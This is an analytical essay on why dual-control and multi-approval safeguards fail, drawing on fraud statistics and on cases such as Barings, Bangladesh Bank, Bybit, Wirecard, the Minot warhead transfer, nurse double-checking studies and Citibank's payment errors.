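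The officers' failure to report the cheating is more worrying than their test scores. The Air Force found out by chance, when agents on a drug investigation searched some officers' phones. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said things could have been very different if one person had spoken up.

Suppose that an average of 20 people knew at any time, and that each had a 1% chance of reporting it in any month. If they decided independently, the chance that all of them would keep quiet for two years is less than 1%. So either each officer's monthly chance of reporting it was far below 1%, or their silence had a common cause. Most of them had taken part, which gave them a reason to fear exposure. That doesn't fully explain the silence of the five who knew but hadn't taken part, though they risked their colleagues' resentment if they reported it and, after a while, punishment for not having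 done so earlier.

Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ordered the investigation, put much of the blame on the ring of four and thought the cheating would probably never have happened without them. The investigation's survey suggests that the problem went beyond those four. According to Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, 60.2% of the officers who answered agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders were aware of improper behavior. "Improper behavior" could include milder things than texting answers, and the investigators concluded that no commander knew about the specific cheating. But they also found evidence that instructors at the training base had led students to expect help on tests, and officers who arrive expecting help are unlikely to report it.

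Wilson said there was no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases. Investigators had held focus groups there, and the Air Force asked every crew member about compromised tests. The investigators didn't search phones without a lead, so the finding depends largely on whether officers were willing to incriminate themselves or their friends.

Insiders at nuclear sites have also conspired to steal. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that many nuclear security systems are designed to stop only a single insider. They cite a group at a large Russian nuclear weapons facility that tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1998. A two-person rule is a sensible defense against a lone thief, but a site that relies on it alone is unprotected if the two people conspire.

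### How often thieves work together

The ACFE's figures come from 2,402 completed investigations of fraud by employees, managers and owners between January 2024 and September 2025. Just under half involved more than one person.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
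| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

Two people who split the median loss evenly would get $62,500 each, only slightly more than a typical lone thief.

Many of these cases did not involve a corrupt checker. Other employees made up 48% of the accomplices, vendors 29% and customers 11%. If a purchasing clerk and a supplier agree on an inflated invoice, the manager who approves it may be honest. Collusion with outsiders also cost more, with a median loss of $372,000 for customers and $240,000 for vendors, compared with $200,000 for other employees.

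The ACFE suggests that losses rise with the number of perpetrators partly because groups can get around controls more easily. That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. Each examiner described only the largest fraud they had investigated in the period, and 29% had investigated more than 20 cases in two years. An examiner who handled 19 small thefts by individuals and one big conspiracy would have described only the conspiracy. If group frauds tend to be bigger, this selection makes them look more common than they are. Losses may also rise with group size because big opportunities attract more people.

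The survey also misses every fraud that nobody discovered. Collusion will be underrepresented if two corrupt approvers are good at hiding what they do, but overrepresented if a larger group is more likely to include someone who talks. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, so the 49% figure is weak evidence of how often approvers collude.

The same problem affects the evidence on countermeasures. Victim organizations with job rotation or compulsory leave had a median loss of $65,000, against $128,000 for those without, and their frauds lasted 8 months rather than 12. But all 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses. Losses were 50% lower with a code of conduct and 36% lower with employee support programs. A written code is unlikely to halve losses. Well-run organizations probably have most of these controls at once and catch thieves sooner for many reasons. The comparison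 could also miss some of the benefit of rotation, because an organization where it prevented fraud altogether would not be in the survey.

Rewards for whistleblowers look weak by this measure. The median loss was $100,000 with them and $108,000 without, though frauds again lasted 8 months rather than 12. Only 14% of the victims offered rewards, and the survey doesn't give their size. In the bribe model, a reward of a few thousand dollars would do nothing to stop a million-dollar fraud.

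There are better reasons to encourage reporting. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the ACFE survey, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Anderson describes a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales of 230 corporate frauds in the United States. Before a 2002 reform of corporate law, employees revealed 19% of the frauds, more than the auditors (14%) or the stock market regulator (6%), even though those who spoke up often lost their jobs. Anderson adds that rewards from government bodies such as tax authorities have encouraged disclosure.

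The ACFE also recommends training employees to recognize fraud. By its own figures, a useful tip was only about 20% more likely where there was training, although the ACFE says trained employees were more than twice as likely to give one. Of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud, 71% had received training, but 67% of all the victim organizations offered it.

### Whether controls are useless against collusion

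Sridhar Ramamoorti, an accountancy professor at Kennesaw State University, told a banking conference that internal controls such as segregation of duties are useless once people collude, according to *Internal controls useless against collusion, fraud expert warns*.

He is nearly right about the second signature by itself. In the worked example with q = 0.2, a thief who could approve a payment alone would expect to gain 700,000. Two willing partners would expect to gain 600,000 between them, so requiring the second signature reduces the expected gain by only 100,000.

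But the claim goes too far, because it considers only partners who have already found each other. Under the two-person rule, a thief must first risk asking someone to help, and some would-be thieves will never find anyone they dare to ask. Fraud statistics don't include them, so people can easily overlook them when judging the rule by the conspiracies that succeeded.

Controls that don't rely on either approver still work when both are corrupt. Someone outside the branch who compared Punjab National Bank's SWIFT messages with its accounts could have found the guarantees missing from the accounts, no matter how many people in the department were involved. Surprise audits and calls to suppliers have the same advantage. These checks fail if the person doing them joins the scheme, but the thieves then have to recruit and pay another person.

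A bank that already requires two signatures would probably benefit more from spending on such outside checks than on a third signature. In the worked example, a third approver reduces the conspirators' expected gain from 600,000 to 500,000. Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 50% reduces it to zero, as long as the bank can still recover its money.

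## One person or one false record behind two approvals

Two approvals can also fail without collusion, because one deception can be enough to get both. One person may give both approvals, one intruder may use two people's logins, or two honest approvers may trust the same false document.

### One person in both jobs

A bank that trades on financial markets normally keeps its traders apart from its back office, the staff who confirm each deal with the other side, record it and arrange payment. The back office checks the traders, so if a trader reports a profit that doesn't exist, it should find that the confirmations and payments don't match.

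Nick Leeson ran both trading and the back office for the British bank Barings in Singapore. He hid his losses in an account there, and Barings collapsed in February 1995. Britain's Board of Banking Supervision found that his control of the back office had made his deception easier, according to a summary of its report in Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament. Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that he give up running the back office, but he kept doing it.

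The auditors' advice came early enough to matter. *The Independent* put the losses at more than £200 million by the end of 1994 and judged that Barings could still have survived if someone had found them then. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), most of the net losses came in the last two weeks of February 1995, when every market in which Leeson held open positions moved against him.

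Some information about the hidden account did reach London, but nobody there analysed it, so Leeson's double role doesn't explain everything. His reported profits came from arbitrage, which exploits small price differences between markets, and Hansard records that managers thought this business carried no risk. The Board said the managers should have found such large profits suspicious. In *Banking and Bookkeeping*, Ross Anderson adds that the managers were earning bonuses from the profits, and that no one at Barings wanted to think their star dealer might be a crook.

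The external auditors and the regulators, including the Bank of England, also missed the losses. To the extent that they worked from records Leeson's back office had produced, they were all relying on Leeson, so they were not separate checks on him. A small overseas office may not have enough staff for two separate departments, but someone at head office could have asked the exchange to send its statements directly to London.

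One person can also supply both approvals without officially holding either job. Anderson points out that a system administrator might create two fictitious users who between them authorize a large payment. He expects the bank's balancing controls to raise an alarm within a day or two. The two-person check would not catch the payment, because the software would have received approvals from two accounts.

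A second signature offers no protection if the bank doesn't check for it. Some companies ask their bank to honor only cheques that carry two signatures. Banks in California began ignoring these requests after they installed new processing equipment, so a cheque with one signature would go through. The companies' own procedures hadn't changed, so an auditor who looked only at those would have found nothing to report.

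### One intruder behind several accounts

In the 2010s, thieves increasingly took over the accounts of two or more finance staff at medium-sized companies and used them to make payments. Anderson observes that taking over two clerks' computers is easier than corrupting two clerks. If all of a company's computers have the same configuration and updates, a weakness in one clerk's computer is probably in the other's too.

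An intruder also avoids most of the difficulties of collusion, since there is no bribe to pay and no risk that an honest checker will report the offer. Random pairing also does little to stop an intruder who can get into any checker's computer.

Anderson says a typical attack of this kind might net half a million dollars, mostly in four-figure payments, because banks may look harder at large ones. That takes at least 50 payments. A company that requires a second approval only above $10,000 would exempt them all, so it also needs a limit on the daily total. It needs to check its account every day too, since American companies that don't notice a fraudulent payment by the following day usually have no redress.

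The best-known theft of this type hit Bangladesh's central bank on 4 and 5 February 2016. North Korean agents appear to have used malware to steal staff credentials, then sent payment orders through the bank's own gateway to the SWIFT network. The orders drew on the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Banks usually have one person enter a SWIFT payment, a second check it and a third authorize it. Anderson counts this as only dual control, because the checker can change the payee and the amount. A dishonest checker therefore needs only the authorizer's help. If Bangladesh Bank followed the usual practice, an intruder with all three people's credentials could have done all three jobs.

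Most of the money was saved by people outside the bank:

| Orders | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to the Philippines | $81 million | Paid; the bank recovered $18 million |
| 1 to Sri Lanka | $20 million | Recovered after the paying bank noticed a spelling error |
| 30 others | $851 million | The Federal Reserve held them for manual review and did not send them |

The thieves ordered transfers of about $952 million and kept $63 million. Checkers at other institutions stopped more than 90% of the total, even though the orders came from the bank's real gateway. These checkers were able to catch the fraud because they looked at the payments themselves and the intruder didn't control their computers. Relying on such checks would still be a mistake, because the Federal Reserve sent five of the transfers, and the thieves might have kept another $20 million without a spelling error.

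Citi's guidance recommends that the bank checker use a separate device, which protects against an intruder who has taken over only the maker's computer. It protects less if both devices run the same software or if one administrator can reset both passwords.

### Honest approvers and one false display

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest theft of its kind at the time. Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, meaning the secret keys needed to move it stayed offline. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, a transfer from the wallet required at least three signers.

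The signers handed control of Bybit's cold wallet to the thieves while thinking they were approving a routine transfer to another of Bybit's own wallets. They had reviewed the transaction on a web page run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and the thieves had tampered with that page. Sygnia, the firm that investigated for Bybit, traced the tampering to a Safe developer's computer, according to interim findings reported in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

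Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers saw the same disguised screen, with the correct address and URL, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. That would explain their approvals even if none of them was dishonest or careless. Ten signers shown the same page would probably have approved the transfer too.

In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits notes that the signers probably relied on a single display. It recommends running a separate verification program on a separate, secure computer and comparing the result with what appears on the signer's hardware wallet, the small device that holds the key. One signer who did this properly could have provided more protection than several who looked again at Safe's page. But the comparison involves long strings of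 characters, and people will be tempted to read only the first few.

Software that looks for unusual transactions might not have caught the theft either. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit crypto theft*, security specialist Vanunu explains that such tools often look for odd patterns. A transaction can seem normal if the attacker has gained privileged access by deception. According to the article, the screening tool in this case, the AI Risk Engine, probably did not cover the developer's computer or the update to Safe's page.

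A company's outside auditors can make the same mistake as Bybit's signers. Wirecard, a German payments company, was one of the 30 companies in the country's main share index. In June 2020 its auditors, EY, disclosed that they could not find €2.1 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's stated assets, that the company claimed to hold in the Philippines. Anderson writes that for three years EY had relied on screenshots that Wirecard supplied instead of verifying the bank statements with the banks.

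The company's managers and its auditors had both vouched for that money, but the auditors' evidence came from the managers, so investors had only the managers' word for it. Wirecard deceived Moody's, Credit Suisse and SoftBank, among others. To the extent that they trusted the audited accounts, their confidence was not independent evidence that the money existed.

EY should have asked the banks directly, but even that works only if the auditor finds the bank independently of the company. When the American drug company McKesson and Robbins collapsed in 1938, a fifth of its recorded assets and inventory turned out not to exist. Its president, Philip Musica, had invented a foreign drug business, including a bogus shipping agent and a fake bank in Montreal. An auditor who wrote to the fake bank at the address the company supplied might well have received a reassuring reply. For the same reason,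 a clerk who phones a supplier about a changed account number should use a number already on file, not the one on the invoice.

After checking Wirecard's claims against evidence from outside its books, the Financial Times reported in 2019 that the company's Dubai subsidiary seemed to have no customers. The address of one supposed subsidiary in the Philippines belonged to a small bus company, and the address of another was a retired seaman's home. Germany's financial regulator responded by opening a criminal investigation of the journalists. As at Barings, separate evidence was available more than a year before the collapse, but those with the power to act on it did not.

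Relying on a single record can also hurt honest people. Britain's Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon to check the shopkeepers who ran most of its branches. Bugs made many of them appear to owe money they didn't, and some went to jail for frauds they had not committed. Anderson notes that many legal systems presume an accounting system is working properly unless someone produces evidence that it isn't. The shopkeepers could hardly produce that evidence without access to the software, and their lawyers had to fight for access.

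### Matching records that different people keep

Accountants have long used the three-way match to address this problem. In Anderson's purchasing example, the accounts clerk does this by comparing the purchase order, the goods receipt and the supplier's invoice. The match works well because each record comes from a different party. If the records differ on what the company ordered, received or owes, the clerk doesn't pay.

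Suppose a company orders 60 laptops at $1,000 each, and the supplier delivers 60 but bills for 100. The company sends the invoice to three managers for approval. All three read it carefully and sign, because the arithmetic is right, they know the supplier, and 100 laptops seems plausible. The company overpays by $40,000.

Now suppose that one approver reads the invoice, another reads the order, and the third reads the store clerk's count. Each types in the number of laptops, and the software pays only if the three numbers match. The numbers are 100, 60 and 60, so the payment stops without the approvers having to be more suspicious or skilled than the three managers were.

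Now the supplier also has to falsify the order and the receipt to get the money. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, and the approvers always accurately report what they see.

| What the three approvers read | Separate sources | Chance that the overcharge passes |
|---|---|---|
| The same invoice | 1 | 100% |
| The invoice, the order and the receipt, with the last two in one database that a single intruder could alter | 2 | 10% |
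| The invoice, the order and the receipt, all kept separately | 3 | 1% |

The company collects three signatures in every row, so a designer who wants to know how well they protect against deception should count the separate sources behind them. Extra readers of one invoice can still catch ordinary mistakes. If the supplier has added up the bill incorrectly, the third manager may notice an error the first two missed.

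The database in the middle row is a common problem. Anderson warns that the separation of duties in accounting software may exist only in the user interface, while technical staff can alter the data underneath. If all the ledgers are views of a single database, a person with access to it and an editing tool may be able to bypass the controls. The purchasing clerk and the store clerk may depend on the same administrator even if they work in different buildings and have never met.

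The match also depends on how well each person observes what they record. A store clerk who counts sealed boxes knows how many arrived but not what is in them. In the early 1960s, an American oil company borrowed millions against tanks that were supposed to hold soybean oil but contained mostly water. American Express, one of the lenders, lost $58 million.

Services are even harder to check than goods. If a consultant bills for 80 hours of advice, there is no delivery to count, and the manager who hired the consultant often confirms that the work was done. The order and the receipt then come from the same person, even if the company uses several forms.

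### Listing which checkers can fail together

Distributed systems, in which many computers must agree even though some may crash or send false messages, use a more general version of the same idea. Their designers first list the groups of computers that could fail together, often called fail-prone sets. Two machines in the same building might form one set because a fire could destroy both. The system then accepts a decision only if no single listed set contains all the machines that support it.

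The same rule works for people. Suppose a company has four possible approvers: two accounts clerks who read the invoice, a purchasing clerk who keeps the orders, and a store clerk who counts deliveries at a warehouse with its own computers. Its list might look like this:

| Event | Approvers it could defeat together |
|---|---|
| A false invoice | Both accounts clerks |
| An intruder in the head-office computers | Both accounts clerks and the purchasing clerk |
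| A bribe to the store clerk | The store clerk |

One intruder could produce the signatures of both accounts clerks and the purchasing clerk, so those three signatures are not enough. Signatures from one accounts clerk and the store clerk are enough, because no listed event defeats both.

If one of the listed events happens, every approver it defeats belongs to the same set. The rule never accepts a group drawn entirely from one set, so any group it accepts includes at least one person the event has not affected. That person can block the approval, provided they actually check and are willing to refuse.

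An ordinary two-person rule is the special case in which every set on the list contains just one person, so any two people can approve. That is reasonable if the only danger is one dishonest or mistaken employee. Bybit required at least three signers, which similarly allowed for the failure of any two, but the false display affected all the signers.

When the store clerk is ill, the company in the example can't approve any payments, because the three remaining approvers all belong to the head-office set. Payments can continue when any one set is unavailable only if no two sets on the list together include every approver. The company could meet this condition by adding an approver at another branch, on a separate network, who phones the supplier and the person who asked for the goods. Either accounts clerk could then approve a payment with the new approver while the store clerk is away.

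SWIFT's original design applied much the same thinking to its records. A regional processing centre in the sender's country logged each message, then SWIFT logged it, then a centre in the recipient's country did. Different service companies generally ran the regional centres. Anderson points out that a banker who wanted to deny having sent a message would have had to subvert the bank's own system and two independent contractors in different countries.

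This method only protects against events that someone has thought of in advance. Bybit would have needed to list a tampered page from its software supplier as something that could deceive every signer. Trail of Bits believes that systematic planning could have prevented the theft, and it may be right, but it published that view four days afterwards, when the weak point was easy to see. Listing every imaginable event doesn't work either, because if one of them could defeat every approver, no group can approve a payment. The company then has to find an approver whom that event wouldn't affect, or accept the risk.

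### When the records agree and the payment is still wrong

Suppose a manager orders 60 laptops that nobody needs, at $1,500 each, from a cousin's shop that normally sells them for $1,000. The shop delivers all 60 and bills the company $90,000. The order, receipt and invoice match, but the company has wasted all of that money. The three records are accurate and come from different people, but they all follow from the manager's request.

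Anderson describes a much larger version from 1986, when South Africa had two official exchange rates. A bank manager who chose the rate for each transfer teamed up with a wealthy Londoner. They moved money to Johannesburg at seven rand to the pound and brought it back the next day at four, turning each £100 into £175. They did this every day for two weeks, until the central bank sent the police. A colleague who checked each transfer against its paperwork could have found the amounts and the rate in order, because the fraud was in the manager's choice of rate.

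To catch this kind of fraud, somebody has to ask whether the company should be making the payment. In Anderson's purchasing example, the cost of the goods appears on the line manager's monthly statement, and the manager's boss reviews the accounts to see whether the division will meet its profit targets. The boss therefore has a reason to question a large bill, but much less reason to question a small one, or any bill in a year when the division is comfortably ahead of its target. A reviewer who checks the bills and knows what laptops cost and how many people work in the department would do better.

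## Complacency: when the second check becomes a signature

An approver can have the right documents, the authority to refuse and no wish to cheat, and still sign without looking. This complacency has several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Relying on the other person

Psychologists call the kind of shirking that Sagan feared among guards social loafing. Clerks who check payments have an understandable reason to do it too. Suppose a careful check catches 90% of bad payments. A clerk working alone who skips the check lets every bad payment through, but with a careful colleague only one in ten gets through, so the clerk's own effort seems to matter much less. When both clerks rely on each other like this, neither checks, and each believes the other did.

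Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses follow this rule and how hospitals have tried to make them. In focus groups at an Australian children's hospital, nurses said they were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in their colleagues. That is sensible for any one dose, but it means that nurses who trust each other are less likely to double-check, even though a trusted colleague can also misread a chart.

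### Fading attention and rare faults

Attention also declines over time. In the classic vigilance experiments, people watching for brief signals missed more of them as the session went on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is different, because an X-ray stays on the screen until the examiner moves on. A payment form also stays in view, so a bored approver still has time to see the fault and is more likely to miss it by moving on too soon.

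Approvers have more reason to move on quickly if they almost never find anything. Wolfe and colleagues tested this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

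*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, which shows that they have come to need more evidence before saying "yes" and haven't simply become worse at seeing. Needing more evidence makes sense when "no" is nearly always the right answer, but not when a single miss could be a disaster.

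Because of this effect, a careful maker can make the checker less effective. Suppose a maker gets 1% of payments wrong, or 10,000 in a million. A checker who missed only 7% of those would let 700 through, but one who misses 30%, as people did in the experiment at that error rate, lets 3,000 through. Only 0.3% of the payments that reach a third approver are then wrong, so that person has even less reason to expect an error.

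At still lower rates, people can miss far more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a computer game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Unfamiliarity may explain some of that gap, since players had seldom seen the rarest items. An approver who has never seen a particular kind of fraud has the same disadvantage.

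These are games and laboratory tasks, where a miss harms no one. But trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Real faults are also often rarer than 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rates in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below that.

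Wolfe's group later tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets in the laboratory. One was to have two people search together, which didn't help, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Two people who search separately might do better, because neither can hurry the other along.

### Being shown the answer

In a primed check, the checker hears or sees the first person's answer before working out their own. For example, a nurse holds up a syringe and says, "Five millilitres, for the boy in bed four." The second nurse sees five millilitres in the syringe and agrees. This confirms only that the syringe holds what the first nurse said. If the first nurse misplaced a decimal point and the right dose is half a millilitre, the second nurse will probably miss the error.

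In an independent check, the second nurse reads the doctor's order and calculates the dose before looking at the syringe. This takes longer, and it can feel like an insult to a colleague who has just given the answer. Most approval software primes the approver by default, because it opens with the maker's figures already filled in.

### What happened on nine hospital wards

The best field measurement of double-checking comes from a study by Westbrook and colleagues, included in Zhao and colleagues' review. Between April and September 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who didn't know the type of check then compared each dose with the patient's chart to find errors.

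The hospital required an independent double-check for most medicines and left it optional for others, such as vitamins and creams. Its written policy barred the two nurses from sharing details of the medicine before or during the check.

| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent check | 36 | 7 |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 409 |
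| No check, or an incomplete one | 231 | 1,161 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |

Nurses double-checked 93.5% of the doses for which the hospital required it, but only 1% of those doses got the independent check that the policy described. The double-checked doses had about as many errors as the others. After adjusting for 13 characteristics of the patient, the nurse and the situation, the researchers estimated that double-checking cut the odds of an error by 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% cut to a 21% increase. They found no clear effect on how serious the errors were either.

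The study doesn't prove that the checks were useless. Only 231 of the doses that needed a double-check went without a complete one, and nurses may have skipped it when the dose was simple, which would make skipping the check look safer than it is. Still, checks this expensive should have a benefit that is easier to find. Each took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours a day, or more than 16 eight-hour shifts, at an annual cost of roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars.

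The prevalence effect can't easily explain this result, because errors were common enough that a nurse who looked for them should have found many. Errors included any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing, and one dose could contain several.

Priming doesn't fully explain it either. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, and the errors were potentially less serious. Almost all of those voluntary checks were primed too. One plausible reason for the difference is that a nurse who chooses to ask for a check has a particular doubt and tells the colleague what it is, while a nurse who has to ask dozens of times a week usually has no doubt to share.

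But the voluntary checks may not have caused the lower error rate. Nurses were more likely to ask for one when they weren't multitasking, and people who aren't multitasking probably make fewer mistakes. The researchers adjusted for multitasking but could not adjust for how conscientious each nurse was. The checks may also have done more good than the measured difference in errors, if nurses asked for help with the doses that worried them most. A trial that assigned the checks at random could separate their effect from these biases.

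The study also can't show whether independent checks work, because the observers saw only 43 of them. Zhao and colleagues recommend independent checks and cite a 2020 review as showing that they catch more dosing errors than primed ones. But elsewhere they note that none of the studies in that review analysed error rates separately for the two kinds. The case for independent checks therefore still rests mostly on reasoning about shared mistakes, with only a little support from hospital data.

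A simulation gives some support to double-checking in general. Researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks and planted errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. With so few pairs, the difference could be partly luck, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. In some pairs, the second nurse reassured the first when the first was right to worry.

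### Why nurses leave checks out

The studies Zhao and colleagues reviewed suggest that much of the trouble with double-checking is practical. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% said interruptions were a barrier, 83% blamed staff shortages and heavy workloads, and 65% said they couldn't always find a second nurse. Nurses elsewhere described skipping the check for drugs they gave often.

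Nurses also often left out the hardest part of the check. When observers in British children's wards followed double-checks through 15 steps, nurses completed 11 of the steps at least 90% of the time but independently checked the dose calculation in only 30% of cases. The calculation most needs an independent check, but redoing it takes more time and thought than reading a label.

Four of the 14 studies covered attempts to improve double-checking. An American rehabilitation unit gave the checking nurse small stickers to sign, and the share of insulin doses with a documented double-check rose from 35% to 72%. That shows more nurses signed, but not how many of them looked at the insulin. A Chinese hospital reported that 100% of its high-risk doses received an independent double-check, based on inspections and nursing records. The Sydney results give reason to doubt that figure.

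A year after a neonatal unit in Malaysia gave its nurses lectures, posters and a standard procedure, covert observers found that the share of doses with a second check of the calculation had fallen from 79% to 5%. The researchers blamed the difficulty of finding a free colleague. The fall probably had other causes too, but the training plainly didn't create time for a second nurse to help.

The most encouraging result came from an American children's hospital that wanted two people to verify the settings on infusion pumps. Staff tested and revised the process 24 times and built the check into a pause that teams already took before each procedure, when the second person was in the room and not busy. The share of cases with a check rose from zero to 90%, and the checkers caught four programming errors before the drug reached a patient.

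### Six nuclear warheads on the wrong aircraft

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber with six nuclear warheads under one wing left Minot, an Air Force base in North Dakota, and flew to another base, Barksdale in Louisiana. The crew thought the 12 cruise missiles they were ferrying, mounted on two racks called pylons, all carried dummy payloads.

The mistake began in the schedule. Maintenance staff at Minot had swapped one pylon for another and removed the warheads from the replacement, but the slides supervisors used at meetings still listed the original pylon, which was fully armed. Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* describes how managers approved the week's work by signing a cover sheet, though nobody had taken them through the complete schedule.

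The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) lists four groups who then had to verify the payload. Raaberg adds a check by the control room that authorized the move. In order, the checks went like this:

| Who | What the rules required | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Team at the storage shelter | Shine a flashlight through a small window in each missile and read the payload label before doing anything else | Let the pylon leave without a proper check |
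| Control room | Look up the pylon's status before allowing it to move | Gave permission without looking; the software listed live warheads |
| Tow crew | Verify the payload before connecting the trailer | Towed the pylon to the aircraft without verifying it |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payload before accepting the load | Accepted it without following the procedure |
| The bomber's radar navigator | Check all 12 missiles | Checked one, on the harmless pylon |

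Under the shelter's two-person policy, the first two people to enter did the flashlight check together. According to the Defense Science Board, checking everything in the shelter should take about 45 minutes. The security log shows the shelter had been open for only 22 minutes when the armed pylon came out. Over the years, crews had begun to connect the trailer before the check was finished, to save time.

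There were other warnings. The harmless pylon had a paper sign on each side to show that it was ready for the ferry flight, and the armed one had none. A maintenance chief who learned which pylons were leaving told a supervisor that one of them had never been through her shop. The supervisor checked a schedule that didn't list that pylon, but a colleague told him it was the wrong schedule. He then checked another schedule and some whiteboard notes, which matched what the colleague had said, and let the move go ahead. But the notes came from the same faulty slides, so they repeated the mistake. He could have sent someone to look at the missiles instead.

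Whether the navigator's check would expose the mistake depended on which missiles it covered. Checking one of the 12 at random would have had a 50% chance of exposing it, and checking one on each pylon would have been certain to.

The groups' failures were not independent. Everyone believed the missiles were harmless because they assumed someone earlier had checked. Raaberg describes the supervisors' failure as "too much trust and no verification". Each additional check may have made this worse by giving the next group another reason to feel safe.

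Raaberg identifies the root cause as the failures of the shelter and towing team, both as a team and as individuals. The Defense Science Board's evidence points to a wider problem. Some of the other crews it spoke to did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each group to check serial numbers and sign for the weapons at every handover, although it kept this requirement for long-range missile warheads. That kind of signature is useful because the signer must first read a number off the weapon.

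The missiles sat unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The crew that came to tow them away had the same reason as everyone else to expect dummy warheads, but they found the real ones because they followed the procedure and checked. In all, 36 hours passed before anyone accounted for the warheads, as PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007) reported.

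### Three approvals and one misunderstanding

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but repaid the whole $894 million loan, which wasn't due until 2023. Three people had approved the payment. When some lenders refused to return the money, Citibank sued, and in 2021 the federal district court in New York explained what had gone wrong.

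To pay only the interest, staff had to enter the transaction in the bank's loan software as though Revlon were repaying the loan in full, then direct the principal into an internal account so that it never left the bank. According to the software's manual, they had to enter that account in three separate fields. The maker, who worked for a contractor in India, filled in only the one labelled "principal". The checker, from the same contractor, approved the entry. So did the final approver, a Citibank manager in Delaware, who wrote back that the principal was going to the internal account.

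The court found that all three believed one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't give the amount. Since $7.8 million was supposed to leave, the warning was easy to accept. The bank noticed the mistake the next day.

The approver seems to have looked at the right field and understood what the maker intended, so this was different from the complacency at Minot. A fourth approver with the same belief about the software would also have agreed, even after re-entering the whole transaction. The approvers needed to see the total about to leave the bank, because anyone who expected $7.8 million would have stopped at a figure more than 100 times as large.

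The district court let the lenders keep about $500 million. An appeals court sided with Citibank in September 2022 (East & Partners, *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal*, 2022). The dispute was over who owned the money and did not change the account of the error. The bank also paid a $400 million fine to a US banking regulator (Lake, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, 2025).

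### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times revealed the error the following February, and The Irish Times also ran the story, as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

A check for possible sanctions violations had stopped four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. A second employee checked the transaction and approved it for processing the next morning.

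This figure was more than 500 times Citigroup's own market value, so nobody needed special knowledge to see that it was wrong. Lake quotes a banking adviser, Anna Kooi, who suggested gaps in training, poorly set alerts or complacency as possible causes. She was judging from outside the bank, but it is hard to see how the second employee could have read the amount and approved it.

A third employee, looking at different evidence from the first two, noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the credit posted. The bank reversed the credit several hours later. Citigroup confirmed a manual error but not the amount, and said that a payment of this size could not have gone out and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving (Estrada, 2025, *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*).

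The claim is believable for $81 trillion, since no bank has that much to send, but it is less reassuring for smaller mistakes. If the employee had entered $28,000 instead of $280, the balances might not have looked odd to anyone. An internal report listed ten cases in 2024, down from 13 the year before, in which Citigroup processed an amount that was wrong by $1 billion or more but recovered the money. Former regulators and bank risk managers told the Financial Times that errors of this size were unusual in the industry. But banks don't have to report them, so nobody can properly compare Citigroup with its competitors.

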